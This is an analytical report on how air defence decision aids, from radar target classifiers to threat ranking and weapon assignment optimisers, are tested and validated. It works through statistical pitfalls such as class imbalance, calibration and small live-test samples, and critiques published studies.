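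### What a test set has to contain

If 50 of 10,000 tracks are hostile, a program that labels every track harmless is right 99.5% of the time. It is more accurate overall than the aid that is right 98% of the time, but it misses every hostile track. Testers therefore need to report the error rate for each class separately.

Tests also need realistic proportions of hostile and harmless tracks. If the two were equally common in a test, 98% of the aid's alarms would be real, against 20% in the example above. Testers seldom have enough hostile flights to be selective about which ones they use. They can reasonably include a higher proportion of hostile flights than they expect in use, as long as they recalculate the alarm figures for the expected proportions.

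"Harmless" is too broad a class for this purpose. Suppose that the 9,950 harmless tracks consist of 9,700 civilian aircraft, of which the aid flags 1%, and 250 friendly military aircraft, of which it flags 40%. The average is still about 2%. If a test set is mostly airliners, the average would hide the danger to the defenders' own pilots.

Volkov, Brechka and colleagues (2026), in *Review and Simulation-Based Analysis of Artificial Intelligence*, report 92.8% accuracy in recognising air targets. They trained their models on synthetic data and on public collections of aerial photographs, one of which covers 15 classes of object. They also simulated 18 attack scenarios, but these did not include the misidentification of civilian aircraft. The 92.8% therefore gives almost no information about how often such a system would label an airliner hostile.

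### Calibration

Many aids display a confidence figure with each label. *Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) defines a model as calibrated if, at every level of confidence, that figure matches how often the model is right.

To check a whole model, testers group its predictions by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share that proved correct. A reliability diagram plots one against the other, and a calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the two, weighted by the number of predictions in each group.

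Calibration depends on the proportion of hostile tracks in the data used for it. If engineers calibrate the 98% aid on a test set that is half hostile, it will give every flagged track a 98% chance of being hostile and every other track a 2% chance.

| | Displayed chance of hostile | Share hostile in the balanced test | Share hostile among the 10,000 tracks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 98% | 98% | 20% |
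| Not flagged | 2% | 2% | 0.01% |

The displayed figure is 78 percentage points too high for the tracks that the crew might fire on. The expected calibration error is still only about 4 points, because 9,752 of the 10,000 tracks are in the harmless-looking group, where the gap is small. Testers should therefore examine the gap for high-confidence hostile labels separately.

The effect also appears outside air defence. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), which studies a space launcher, links a calibration problem in its classifier to a change in class proportions. *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) found, in simulations and on film reviews, that calibration got worse as one class became rarer. Drawing on earlier work, the medical paper *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (2026) lists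 the confidence figures and the rule that turns a score into a decision among the things a change in proportions affects.

If only the proportions have changed, the correction is simple. The displayed 98% corresponds to odds of 49 to 1. The old prior odds were 1 to 1 and the new ones are 1 to 199, so the corrected odds are 49 to 199, or about 20% again. But somebody has to estimate the new proportions, which may change within an hour when an attack begins. The correction also fails if the hostile aircraft look different from those in the test.

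Good calibration is also a property of groups of predictions. *Geometric Calibration and Neutral Zones for Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Class Classification* (2025) points out that a calibrated model can give the same 70% confidence to an easy case and a hard one, so calibration alone doesn't show which single prediction to trust. A crew has this problem whenever it has to decide about one aircraft.

### Recognising aircraft from radar echoes

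A radar signature is attractive as evidence because it needs no cooperation from the aircraft. Besides the micro-Doppler patterns that help separate drones from birds, classifiers often use a high-resolution range profile, which records how strongly each slice of an aircraft reflects along the radar's line of sight. The thickness of a slice is

speed of light / (2 × bandwidth),

or 37.5 cm for a bandwidth of 400 MHz. An aircraft 40 m long and flying straight towards such a radar fills a little over 100 slices, with peaks at its strongest reflectors.

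The range profile changes as the aircraft turns, because the distances along the line of sight change. *High-Resolution Range Profile Classifiers Require Aspect-Angle Awareness* (2026), which mostly used measured profiles of ships, found that classifiers did better when they also received the viewing angle, and that estimated angles were good enough. If the estimate comes from the tracker, an error in the track can also mislead the classifier, so the track and the classifier's output are no longer independent evidence.

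Published accuracies on familiar aircraft are often high, but they can be much lower on measured data than on simulated data. In *Teaching large language models to see in radar* (2025), Bi, Xu and colleagues gave several classifiers 20 examples of each aircraft type. A standard classifier scored 98% on simulated profiles and 84% on measured ones. A method that gave the profiles as text to the language model GPT-4.1 scored 86% and 57% respectively.

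The two data sets contained different aircraft, and the simulated radar had finer resolution (15 cm against 37.5 cm), so the drop cannot be attributed entirely to simulation. Bi and colleagues also did not train on one data set and test on the other, so their results do not show how a classifier trained on one radar would perform on another. This is a serious gap because a change of bandwidth alone changes the thickness of every slice. A military that wants to move a classifier to a different radar would have to test it on that radar.

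There is better evidence on disturbed signals. *Robust HRRP Recognition under Interrupted Sampling Repeater Jamming* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a classifier on measured radar profiles of five airliner types with deliberate interference. The classifier was right 97% of the time when the interference had the same settings as in training, and 89% when the settings were new. Five comparison models scored 88% to 95% with the training settings and 72% to 82% with new ones. All the new settings were for one known kind of interference, so an entirely unfamiliar kind could well reduce accuracy further.

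Aircraft types missing from the training data are a separate problem. In *AirGuard*, Luo, Chu and colleagues (2026) trained and tested a network to tell drones from birds, using 237,600 image samples they generated from simulated echoes. A network with only those two labels would have to classify a light aeroplane as a drone or a bird, and a test on drones and birds alone would not show which.

Some classifiers do well in tests without learning much about the aircraft. *MFN Decomposition and Related Metrics for High-Resolution Range Profiles Generative Models* (2026) warns that biases in range-profile data can produce satisfactory accuracy this way. Shulman (2026), in *How Much Do RF Drone Benchmarks Overstate?*, measured a related effect in recordings of drones' radio transmissions. A classifier that had to tell two drone models apart scored 0.74 when pieces of the same recording appeared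 in both the training and test data. When Shulman held out whole recordings, it scored 0.46, about chance, so it had apparently learned to recognise the recordings. There were only four recordings of each drone, so 0.46 is a rough figure, but a drop to chance is reason to doubt tests that split recordings between training and test data.

### The "unknown" output

Many classifiers can only assign labels from a fixed list. Standard Bayesian software has the same limit, because its probabilities must add up to 100% over the listed options. If the true answer is not on the list, the least unlikely option can still receive a high probability.

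Farrell (2022), in *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification*, illustrates this with a patient who sees two doctors. One considers migraine 99% likely, the other considers allergies 99% likely, and both consider a stroke 1% likely. Each rules out the other's main diagnosis, so the usual calculation leaves only a stroke, with a probability of 100%. Farrell's alternative leaves the stroke at 0.01% instead of scaling it up to 100%, and assigns the remaining 99.99% to "none of these".

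The absurd result depends largely on the zeros. A Bayesian could avoid it by never ruling anything out completely, or by adding "something else" to the list. The disagreement could also mean that one doctor is wrong. In air defence, two sources may conflict because the aircraft is of an unlisted type, a sensor has failed, or the software has attached evidence from two aircraft to one track. All three are good reasons to withhold a label, but the crew would respond to each differently, so an aid should also show which sources conflict.

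Recognising that an aircraft is unfamiliar is technically difficult. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026), in *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, observe that drone classifiers "fail silently" on types missing from their training data. Their own method correctly labelled 91% of simulated drones and birds of known types, but it gave an unknown type a higher unfamiliarity score than a known one only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In another test, where a racing drone was the only unknown type, the figure was about 25%, meaning that the method usually scored the racing drone as more familiar than the known types.

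The paper instead emphasises that the method sorts unknown drones into the right groups almost perfectly when there are two unknown types. This sorting is useful only after the software has identified the drones as unknown. Ordinary training with added noise and small shifts worked just as well for sorting.

An aid can also output "unknown" when the evidence is too weak, which is easier to build because it needs only a threshold. Ralston considers a rule that allows the software to wrongly declare at most 1% of friends hostile and at most 1% of hostile aircraft friendly, and otherwise requires it to make no declaration. By his figures, the four-source system would leave about half of the hostile aircraft undeclared.

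The crew then has to take time to resolve them, by repeating the IFF question, asking another unit, watching for longer or sending a fighter to look. Any of these may be possible for a distant airliner. But the frigate in the earlier example had about 37 seconds left for identification and everything after it, and three more turns of its radar would take up 12 of those seconds. Waiting may still be unavoidable, because telling a drone from a bird usually takes longer observation than detection does, as Luo and colleagues note.

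A system that fires unless the crew objects may engage an unknown track when time runs out, if its rules treat "unknown, assume enemy" as a target. Testers should decide before a trial how unknown tracks will be treated and include this in the results, because an aid can reach a very low error rate by labelling every difficult track "unknown". For each class of aircraft, they should report the share of tracks labelled "unknown", the error rate among the rest and the time the crew took to resolve the unknowns. If an aid labels 5% of 10,000 tracks "unknown", the crew has 500 to sort out.

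## Ranking threats and recommending a weapon

When a crew faces several hostile and unknown tracks, threat evaluation ranks them, and weapon assignment uses the ranking to choose the weapons. Testers can check a track against an aircraft's recorded position, and a "friend" label against the aircraft's real owner, but they have no such record for threat. A threat score estimates the harm an aircraft would do if nobody stopped it, and defenders usually try to stop it. Many developers have therefore started from the judgement of experienced people.

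### The cues that naval crews use

Liebhaber and Feher (2002), in *Air Threat Assessment*, draw together several studies of US Navy personnel, who had an average of three and a half years at sea in the air defence teams of Aegis ships. The studies identified 18 cues, of which a participant typically used between 6 and 13. Liebhaber and Feher weighted each cue by how often and how early the participants used it. Six stood out, in this order:

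1. the country the aircraft probably came from;
2. its IFF response;
3. intelligence reports;
4. altitude;
5. distance from a commercial air route;
6. the type of radar it was transmitting with.

Participants started by guessing the kind of aircraft, such as an airliner or a fighter, rather than simply adding up the evidence. The guess gave them what Liebhaber and Feher call a template: a set of relevant cues, an expected range for each cue and a starting level of threat. The better the aircraft fitted its template, the lower they rated the threat, so a supposed airliner flying much lower than expected would get a higher rating.

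When data conflicted with their template, participants fitted the data into it, and in about 36% of such cases they offered an explanation for the mismatch. The studies found no sign that participants switched to another template. Liebhaber and Feher want an aid to protect crews from this kind of bias, but they also want its priority list to match human lists closely. These aims conflict whenever the bias has affected the human list.

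The model follows the participants' method. It checks the six main cues first and stops if all are as expected. Otherwise it goes on to the template's other cues. Each cue's value changes a rating on a scale from 1 to 7. Near a coast, for example, a speed of 250 knots adds 0.2 and 500 knots adds 1.8.

The model's ratings correlated at 0.71 with those of 17 experienced participants. This is weak evidence even of agreement, though Liebhaber and Feher call it a successful validation. The p-value they report (0.022) is what a standard test would give for about ten tracks, and with so few, the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. Even a perfect correlation would show only that the model agrees with the participants, who may be wrong.

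Air defence officers told the researchers that threat was a fuzzy concept and that a numerical score gave a false sense of accuracy. They preferred ratings of "high", "medium" and "low", so the proposed display uses those words, with bars that show how much each cue raises or lowers the rating.

### Flags and geometry

*Real-time threat evaluation in a ground based air defence environment* (Roux and van Vuuren, 2008) proposes an aid that runs three kinds of model side by side: flags, geometric measures and a probabilistic model.

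A flag draws the operator's attention to an aircraft. Some flags mark a broken rule, such as entry into a prohibited zone, and others mark a change from the aircraft's own earlier behaviour, such as a speed well outside its usual range. Flags require almost no knowledge of the enemy, but they cannot show which of two flagged aircraft is more dangerous.

Geometric measures can rank aircraft by threat. They score each pair of aircraft and defended asset, usually from 0 to 1, based on how long the aircraft would take to reach the asset, how directly it is heading there, or how close it will pass on its current course.

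Suppose an aircraft is 40 km east and 5 km north of the asset, flying west at 250 m/s. It will be closest after 40,000 / 250 = 160 seconds, when it passes 5 km to the north. Roux and van Vuuren suggest one way to score its course, using the cosine of the angle between the course and the direction from the aircraft to the asset. The score is 1 for an aircraft heading straight for the asset and 0 for one flying across or away.

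| Time until closest pass | Distance from asset | Course score | Flying time to asset if it turned now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 s | 40.3 km | 0.99 | 161 s |
| 40 s | 11.2 km | 0.89 | 45 s |
| 20 s | 7.1 km | 0.71 | 28 s |
| 0 s | 5.0 km | 0 | 20 s |

The projected pass distance is 5 km in every row. The course score falls as the aircraft gets closer and reaches zero when the aircraft is 20 seconds from the asset, not counting the time it needs to turn. An aid that used only this score would therefore rank the aircraft lowest when it was nearest. A score based on the time to the asset would rise as the aircraft approached, because a shorter time counts as a greater threat.

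These figures measure how soon the aircraft could attack, but they are weak evidence of whether it will. An airliner on a route 5 km north of the asset would produce the same table, as would a friendly aircraft returning to base or an attacker that planned to turn late or release a weapon from 5 km away. At the start, a turn of only 7 degrees would take the aircraft over the asset, and an error of up to two degrees in the measured course would put the projected pass anywhere between 3.6 and 6.4 km from it. A late turn would be much better evidence of intent, but it would leave the crew less than a minute to respond.

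Combining scores can introduce further errors. *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009) lists speed as evidence of both an aircraft's capability and its intent, so a formula that added the two would count speed twice. Roux and van Vuuren average each aircraft's scores over all the defended assets, weighted by importance. With ten equally important assets, an aircraft that scores 1 for one asset and 0 for the rest averages 0.1. It ranks below an aircraft that scores 0.3 for all ten, although the first may be diving at its target. Testers should include such a case, and the aid could display each aircraft's highest single score as well as its average.

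### Probabilistic models

Roux and van Vuuren's most elaborate model estimates the chance that an aircraft will destroy a particular asset:

chance of an attack × chance of a hit if it attacks × chance that a hit destroys the asset.

If these probabilities are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4, their product is 0.06. The software repeats the calculation for each plausible combination of aircraft, weapon and attack technique, and weights the results by how likely each combination is. The result has a clear meaning, unlike a score that blends speeds and distances, but it depends on knowing the enemy's weapons and habits. Roux and van Vuuren describe data on enemy manoeuvres and doctrine as "near impossible to obtain". If the chance of an attack in the example is between 0.1 and 0.6, and the other two probabilities stay the same, the result is between 0.02 and 0.12. That range may be enough to move the aircraft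 from the bottom of the list to the top.

They therefore suggest running this model in the background until it recognises a pattern, and letting each operator choose which models to use. Letting operators choose makes testing harder, because two crews with the same software could in effect have different aids, and a test of one configuration would reveal little about another.

A Bayesian network is a more flexible way to combine uncertain clues. It is a diagram of variables, such as intent, aircraft type, course and altitude, with arrows from causes to effects and a table of probabilities for each variable. When the crew observes some of the variables, the software updates the probabilities of the others. If altitude is missing, the software can still calculate these probabilities without inventing a value for it.

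The network can also represent context, such as a nearby air route. Suppose that 1% of tracks in an area are attackers and that 80% of attackers pass within 5 km of the asset. If only 20% of harmless aircraft pass that close, a projected pass within 5 km raises the chance of an attack from 1% to about 4%. If an air route runs there and 90% of harmless aircraft pass that close, the same projected pass lowers the chance to slightly below 1%. An attacker could also follow the air route, but the network would allow for this only if its builders had thought of it.

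*A Bayesian network approach to threat evaluation* (Johansson and Falkman, 2008) describes a system of this kind, designed to cope with imperfect observations, and analyses its performance in one synthetic scenario. One scenario can show that the scores respond sensibly to events, but checking whether a displayed 70% is right 70% of the time requires many.

Evidential networks, a related method, can leave some belief uncommitted when the evidence does not distinguish between the possibilities. Benavoli, Ristic and colleagues, in *An Application of Evidential Networks to Threat Assessment*, used one to estimate threat from evidence about intent and capability. *An Evidential Network Approach Applied to Threat Evaluation in Above Water Warfare*, an Australian defence research report, describes the method as more likely to produce realistic priorities but considerably more complex mathematically.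 Leaving belief uncommitted is an advantage, but showing that the priorities are more realistic would require knowing the correct ones.

### A neural network that learned a formula

A neural network learns from examples how the clues combine, so nobody has to write this down. Each example pairs a description of an aircraft with the correct answer. For threat evaluation, the difficulty is obtaining those correct answers.

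Taşdemir and Atan (2026), in *Threat assessment model in air defense systems using Artificial Neural Networks*, report a correlation above 95% and conclude that their network predicts threat levels accurately. The correlation measures how closely the network's output matched a score they had constructed themselves in four steps.

The researchers first collected 223 aircraft descriptions, each with a threat score, from the results tables of 56 earlier studies. Those studies had calculated the scores using methods such as fuzzy logic, expert weights and Bayesian networks, so the scores were not records of what aircraft did.

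Second, Taşdemir and Atan described every aircraft by 26 criteria, including distance, speed, IFF status and intent. This required 5,798 values. They found only 1,552 in the studies and estimated the other 4,246, or 73%, from similar cases.

Third, they calculated a second threat score for each aircraft as a weighted sum of the criteria. Each criterion's weight is the number of studies they found that used it, divided by the total for all criteria. Distance has a weight of 0.133 because 49 studies used it, and missile launch status has a weight of 0.008 because three did, so an aircraft's distance counts 16 times as much as whether it has already launched a missile. IFF status, which came second among the US Navy participants' cues, has a weight of 0.046.

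Finally, they combined the two scores:

target score = √(published score × weighted sum).

If the published score is 0.5 and the weighted sum is 0.72, the target is √0.36 = 0.6. Taşdemir and Atan trained the network to produce this target from the same 26 criteria they had used for the weighted sum. The weighted sum was therefore an exact function of the network's inputs, and earlier researchers had often calculated the published score from similar inputs. A high correlation shows that the network reproduced the formula well, but not that its threat assessments were correct.

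The correlation of 0.962 is probably too high, even as a measure of imitation. It comes from about 45 test cases and is the best of four reported runs. A second run with the same settings reached 0.946, and two runs with different settings reached 0.914 and 0.888. Taşdemir and Atan also say they filled gaps using cases with similar threat scores. If they did this before separating the test cases, as the order of their account suggests, information about the answers leaked into the inputs.

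They defend the combined score as a fair average of different countries' and researchers' views, and note that the published scores were close to the weighted sums, with an average difference of 0.04. But the formula they print averages positive and negative differences, which can cancel out. Even if the two calculated scores were close, that would not show that either was right.

In a demonstration with five aircraft, the network gave a bomber the highest score, 0.73, and gave 0.59 to an aircraft designed to attack air defences. Taşdemir and Atan attribute the lower score to the second aircraft's longer weapon range, 28 against 10. Many defenders would consider an aircraft that can fire from further away more dangerous, especially if its job is to destroy their radar. Eleven of the 26 criteria were blank for all five aircraft, including distance, which has the largest weight. All five had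 the IFF status "foe", so the demonstration did not test whether the network would rank an airliner low.

Taşdemir and Atan acknowledge that they have not fully tested the network on noisy, incomplete data in combat conditions, and they list its lack of transparency as a weakness. They still suggest using its scores to prioritise automatic engagements, a use their evidence does not support.

### No true value to test against

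Threat rankings are hard to validate because an aircraft's intent often remains unknown, and more data or a better network would not change that. If a crew shoots down an aircraft, nobody learns for certain whether it would have attacked. If the aircraft turns away, the pilot may have been deterred or may never have meant any harm. Some researchers avoid this difficulty by defining threat as something software can calculate. *Threat-Based Resource Allocation Strategy for Target Tracking in a Cognitive Radar Network* (2023) defines it as a value between 0 and 1 based on motion alone. An airliner can therefore receive a high threat score even when the software calculates the value correctly.

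Testers can run an aid on recordings of civilian air traffic and count how often it ranks a harmless aircraft as a serious threat. These recordings contain enormous numbers of airliners that flew past and landed normally, and so were not attacking. The opposite error, ranking a real attacker too low, is harder to measure because real attacks are much rarer and militaries often keep the data secret. Testers need a substitute for the missing true threat value, and the three common ones are expert rankings, scripted scenarios and simulated damage.

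Expert rankings are easy to obtain and draw on knowledge that no formula contains. *A Method of Risk Analysis and Threat Management Using Analytic Hierarchy Process* (Sahni and Das, 2026) uses two established techniques to turn expert opinions into scores. In the first, the analytic hierarchy process, experts compare factors two at a time and software converts their answers into weights. The second, TOPSIS, then ranks aircraft by how close each one is to an imaginary worst case. These calculations can reveal contradictions in an expert's answers, but they can't detect answers that are consistent and wrong.

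Experts also disagree about engagement priority. Taşdemir and Atan asked 38 of them to rank 20 types of target and found large differences. They used the averages and medians, which may not match any one expert's view. If experts agree only moderately with one another, an aid's close agreement with their average means little. Testers should at least publish how well the experts agreed with one another before reporting how well the aid agreed with them.

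Commercial pressure works in the same direction. Roux and van Vuuren write that developers can only sell a product if its output confirms what operators already think. Crews may like such an aid, but it is least useful when they are wrong.

In a scripted scenario, the tester decides in advance which aircraft will attack, so the correct answer is known. The script can include harmless aircraft that behave suspiciously and attackers that behave normally, but it contains only the attacks its writer imagined. If the same people write the script and build the aid, they may assume in both that attackers fly fast, low and straight at their target, and the aid will then perform very well in the test. Using separate teams reduces this risk, though they may still rely on the same doctrine or textbook.

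Simulations can test whether a threat ranking serves its purpose, which is to limit damage to the defended assets. *A survivability-based testbed for comparing threat evaluation algorithms* (Johansson and Falkman, 2008) describes software that compares threat evaluation methods by how well those assets survive. Evaluators then don't have to decide whether a threat score of 0.6 was right. But the result also depends on the simulated weapons and the method for assigning them, and with some numbers of interceptors even a badly wrong ranking causes no extra damage, as the example below shows. The test also favours an aid that fires at everything, unless the simulation includes friendly and civilian aircraft and counts their loss.

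For most purposes, the most useful test probably combines attacks scripted by an independent team with recorded civilian traffic, and scores the aid by damage to both defended assets and harmless aircraft. Experts could then examine the cases where they and the aid disagreed. *Development and Demonstration of a Performance Evaluation Framework* (Truter, 2016) found no general framework in the open literature for evaluating aids that combine threat evaluation with weapon assignment. Its own framework includes measures of asset survival, economy, engagement effectiveness and adaptability.

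### The weapon assignment calculation

Weapon assignment has a much clearer objective. The standard one is to minimise the expected value of the threats that survive:

expected loss = sum over all threats of [value × chance of surviving every shot].

If the shots are independent, the chance that the threat survives all of them is (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …, where each p is the chance that one interceptor destroys it.

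Suppose two threats have values of 10 and 4, and the crew has three interceptors, each with a 0.7 chance of destroying either threat. A threat survives one shot with probability 0.3, two with 0.09 and three with 0.027.

| Interceptors at the threat worth 10 | Interceptors at the threat worth 4 | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0.27 + 4 = 4.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.9 + 1.2 = 2.10 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 + 0.36 = 3.36 |
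| 0 | 3 | 10 + 0.108 = 10.11 |

The best plan sends two interceptors at the more valuable threat and one at the other. If the threat evaluation software reverses the two values, the same optimiser sends two interceptors at the wrong threat, and the real expected loss rises 60%, from 2.10 to 3.36. The optimiser has made no error, and its own figure for expected loss is still 2.10 because it calculates with the reversed values. Neither the crew nor a test of the optimiser alone would detect the problem.

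With four interceptors, the best plan is to fire two at each threat even if the values are reversed, so the expected loss is 1.26 either way. With five, reversing the values again raises the loss by 60%. A simulation that used four interceptors would therefore give the correct and reversed rankings the same score. Testers who judge threat evaluation by simulated damage need to vary the number of interceptors.

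Identity errors also affect the plan through the values. If an airliner is mislabelled as hostile and has a high value, the optimiser counts its survival as a loss and assigns interceptors to shoot it down.

The assumption that interceptors hit or miss independently also needs checking. If the two fired at the first threat share a weakness, so that both hit or both miss, the second adds nothing. The two-and-one plan then has an expected loss of 3 + 1.2 = 4.2, twice the displayed figure. Using a different type of interceptor for the second shot would be better, but the optimiser will recommend this only if its model includes the dependence.

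In the example, a greedy method finds the best plan by assigning each interceptor in turn to the threat where it reduces the expected loss most. The first interceptor goes to the threat worth 10, where it reduces the expected loss by 7. The second goes to the other threat, where it reduces the loss by 2.8, compared with 2.1 at the first threat. The third goes to the first threat. The method always finds the best plan when all the interceptors have the same chance of success against any given threat. When the chances differ between interceptors, it can miss the best plan, and exact methods can become very slow because the general problem is NP-complete, as Roux and van Vuuren note in their 2007 review.

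Greedy methods are nevertheless competitive. The thesis *Evaluating the Performance of TEWA Systems* tested several algorithms on assignments made at a single moment. Particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate plans move towards the best ones found so far, worked well in real time for up to about ten targets and ten firing units. For larger problems, an improved greedy method and a genetic algorithm that started from the greedy plan gave better results. A new optimiser that beats only a crude rule may therefore be no better than existing methods.

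### What newer optimisers have been compared with

*Optimizing Threat Response in Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (Starý, Marek and Bilinová, 2026) compares a method that weighs several criteria with a rule that engages the closest threat first, using the first suitable interceptor. The method uses fixed weights rather than learned ones, but the study shows how much the choice of baseline and score matters. In each simulated attack, 15 interceptors faced 20 threats, including drones, rockets and missiles. The method raised expected kills by 10.7%, from 5.91 to 6.54, but the same change reduced the expected number of threats that got through by only 4.5%, from 14.09 to 13.46.

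The kill count gives equal weight to a small drone and a ballistic missile, unlike the standard objective, and this may matter a great deal here. The average time to spare in an engagement rose from 208 to 478 seconds, which the paper presents as a more robust defence. But with the ranges, speeds and reaction times listed, no interceptor needs more than about 95 seconds to reach a threat within its range, so faster interceptors alone cannot explain a gain of 270 seconds. The method must have shifted towards threats further from impact. Some of the extra kills may therefore be slow drones, engaged in place of more urgent targets. A comparison of value-weighted losses would settle the question.

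Starý and colleagues also report a 29% rise in "total utility", but their method maximises that quantity and the simple rule does not include it, so some increase was almost guaranteed. They describe their checks as verification of the program's logic, not validation against firing data.

Volkov and colleagues make the larger claim for learned software. In their simulations, central control with AI functions raised the probability of a successful interception by 12 to 15% compared with "traditional command schemes". They do not describe those schemes or give the original probability. If it was 60%, the new figure would be 67 to 69% if the increase is relative, or 72 to 75% if it is in percentage points.

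It is also unclear what produced the gain. The simulated system both connected separate batteries, sensors, jamming equipment and cyber defences and added learned models. Sharing one air picture could by itself stop two batteries from firing at the same target. The system also prevented the attack from reaching its target in 15 of 18 simulated cases, but there are no results for a conventional system in the same cases, so this shows little about the contribution of AI. Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that they did no field tests.

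Their literature review mentions work by Zhao and others in which reinforcement learning, a method of training software through rewards, reduced response times. It gives no figures, and faster assignments are not necessarily better. The German Aerospace Center's language model, described earlier, did only about as well as classical algorithms. A fair test would give a learned optimiser, a good greedy method and an exact solver the same tracks, threat values, hit probabilities and time limit. It would then repeat the comparison with some threat values wrong, because the values an optimiser receives in use will not be perfect.

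## Testing in simulation and how much testing is enough

Most evidence about air defence aids comes from simulation, because only a simulation can repeat the same attack thousands of times with one thing changed. Real attacks are rare, live firings are expensive and dangerous, and testers cannot safely recreate a mistaken engagement by sending an airliner with a broken transponder towards an armed battery. The Pentagon office DOT&E oversees operational tests, which use typical users and realistic threats and conditions. Its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls live testing across all combat scenarios "simply not feasible".

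Even unarmed targets can be dangerous. In February 1983 a target drone struck the frigate USS *Antrim* during a test of its self-defence weapons and killed a civilian instructor. The same type of drone injured two sailors on the cruiser USS *Chancellorsville* in November 2013, in a supposedly low-risk test. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources* describes both accidents and says the US Navy does not let supersonic targets fly directly at a crewed ship, so it uses an unmanned, remotely controlled ship for those tests. Equipping one to test Aegis, the combat system on American destroyers, would have cost an estimated $284 million, although the Navy could have recovered $228 million by later moving the equipment to a new destroyer.

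### From scripted scenarios to live radars

The cheapest test is a scripted scenario that runs entirely in software. Testers can rerun it with a single change, such as switching off one airliner's transponder, so it is useful for finding faults in the logic and comparing versions of an aid. But the radar echoes are calculated and the attacks are scripted, so the results may not hold for real echoes or for attacks the script leaves out.

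Replaying recorded radar data adds real waves, birds and weather to a test, which can change the results. In the Ministry of Defence tracker study described earlier, the ranking of the trackers changed when they moved from simulated data to recordings. But a recording can't respond to the aid's recommendations, so if the aid recommends a shot, the aircraft carries on as it did on the day. Many modern radars also point their beams partly according to their current tracks, so a better tracker would have pointed the beam elsewhere and collected plots that the recording does not contain. Replay is therefore better evidence about tracking and identification than about weapon choice.

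Testers can also feed simulated signals into the real computers and combat software. This can expose faults that a pure computer model might leave out, such as overloaded networks or messages that two systems interpret differently. *A Case Study of T&E Data Supporting A Simulation* (Ortiz, 2006) describes a test bed of this kind for LPD 17, a class of American amphibious ships. The test bed linked real hardware and software at several sites to computer models of missiles, radars and the sea. It did not run in real time, so it provided weaker evidence about timing faults.

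Some tests come closer to combat by having a real radar track a real object and simulating only the weapon. DOT&E reports that in March 2024 the destroyer USS *Jack H. Lucas* took part in a test against a real ballistic missile target with a simulated interceptor. Such a test covers the actual radar, software and target, but it cannot show that a real interceptor would have hit.

Testers can also run an aid beside a working radar, with no connection to any weapon, and log every airliner it would have labelled hostile. Heathrow handles about 1,300 flights a day, so a radar nearby could observe 30,000 flights in just over three weeks. These logs are probably the best available evidence on false hostile labels, though they cover the same airlines flying the same routes every day and include no attackers.

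### What a clean record proves

If an aid's true error rate is p, the chance of no errors in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the highest error rate that would still produce a clean record 5% of the time:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

| Runs without an error | 95% upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 80 | 3.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,600 | 0.19% |
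| 30,000 | 0.01% |

Twenty live firings without a failure, an unusually large number for a test programme, are still consistent with a failure rate as high as about one in seven. To show an error rate below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 error-free runs, which would take 82 years at one firing a day. If one run produces an error, they need about 47,000 in total. Even that error rate may be too high, because a crew that watches 200 harmless tracks a day would see one falsely labelled hostile about every 50 days.

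A simulation can produce 30,000 runs, but they all use the same equations and therefore share the same mistakes. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the simulation omits a weakness that would make the system fail in 5% of real engagements. Simulated runs cannot reveal that weakness, so however many of them succeed, the expected failure rate is still at least 0.1 × 5% = 0.5%, which is 50 times the bound in the table.

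Twenty live runs without a failure would lower the probability that the weakness exists from 10% to about 4%, because a system with the weakness would have only a 36% chance of passing all twenty. Live runs are valuable because their results can contradict the simulation's.

Testers can learn more from each run by measuring how well the system performed instead of only whether it succeeded. A pass/fail test records the same result for a missile stopped 5 km away and one stopped at 500 m. DOT&E calculated that proving one pass/fail requirement for the Navy's SPY-6 radar would have taken hundreds of missile surrogates, and the Navy switched to measures such as time and range. Such measures work well when a quantity shrinks gradually before it causes a failure. They help much less with sudden errors, such as two tracks swapping aircraft, because the position error may look normal both before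 and after the swap.

### The US Navy's ship self-defence assessment

The Navy's assessment of ship self-defence is the best-documented attempt to combine a few live firings with many simulated ones. Its main measure is the "probability of raid annihilation", the chance that a ship defeats every missile in a raid. DOT&E's *Air Warfare (AW) Ship Self-Defense Enterprise* describes three phases: live firings from the unmanned test ship, live firings from the ship being assessed, and simulated raids. The live results are supposed to validate the simulation, which then covers threats and conditions the Navy cannot stage.

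For LPD 17, Ortiz describes 20 types of event, one for each combination of five threats, two locations and two radar signatures of the ship. Each type had 80 runs, covering eight directions of attack, five times of day and two seasons. That made 1,600 runs, none of which included rain. At two hours per run and eight runs a day, they would take 40 working weeks.

The overall score averages the 20 events equally. If one of the five missiles always got through and the ship always defeated the other four, the score would still be 80%. The plan also calls for a separate score for each threat, which would reveal the problem.

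Testers begin validation by reproducing a live firing in the test bed and comparing the simulated firing with the real one. They need live data to accredit the test bed, but would like an accredited test bed to plan the firings that supply the data, which Ortiz calls a chicken-and-egg dilemma. The LPD 17 team used separate models for the predictions it needed to plan its firings.

Comparing the results is harder than it sounds, because there may be one live event for each threat and dozens of simulated ones. Thomas and Dickinson (2015), in *Validating the Probability of Raid Annihilation Testbed Using a Statistical Approach*, propose a method for a later amphibious ship, USS *America*. Instead of asking only whether the ship survived, they compare quantities such as the range at which the radar first detected each missile:

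detection range = average + effect of live or simulated + effect of threat + interaction + variation between events + remaining variation.

A large "live or simulated" effect means the simulation is wrong in general, while a large interaction means it is wrong for particular threats. The variation between events matters because two missiles in the same raid fly alike, so the radar tends to detect them at similar ranges. Thomas and Dickinson demonstrated this with 24 invented detection ranges from 12 events, with no true difference between live and simulated results. An analysis that treated all 24 ranges as independent found a statistically significant difference (p = 0.0485), but one that allowed for the pairing did not (p = 0.21).

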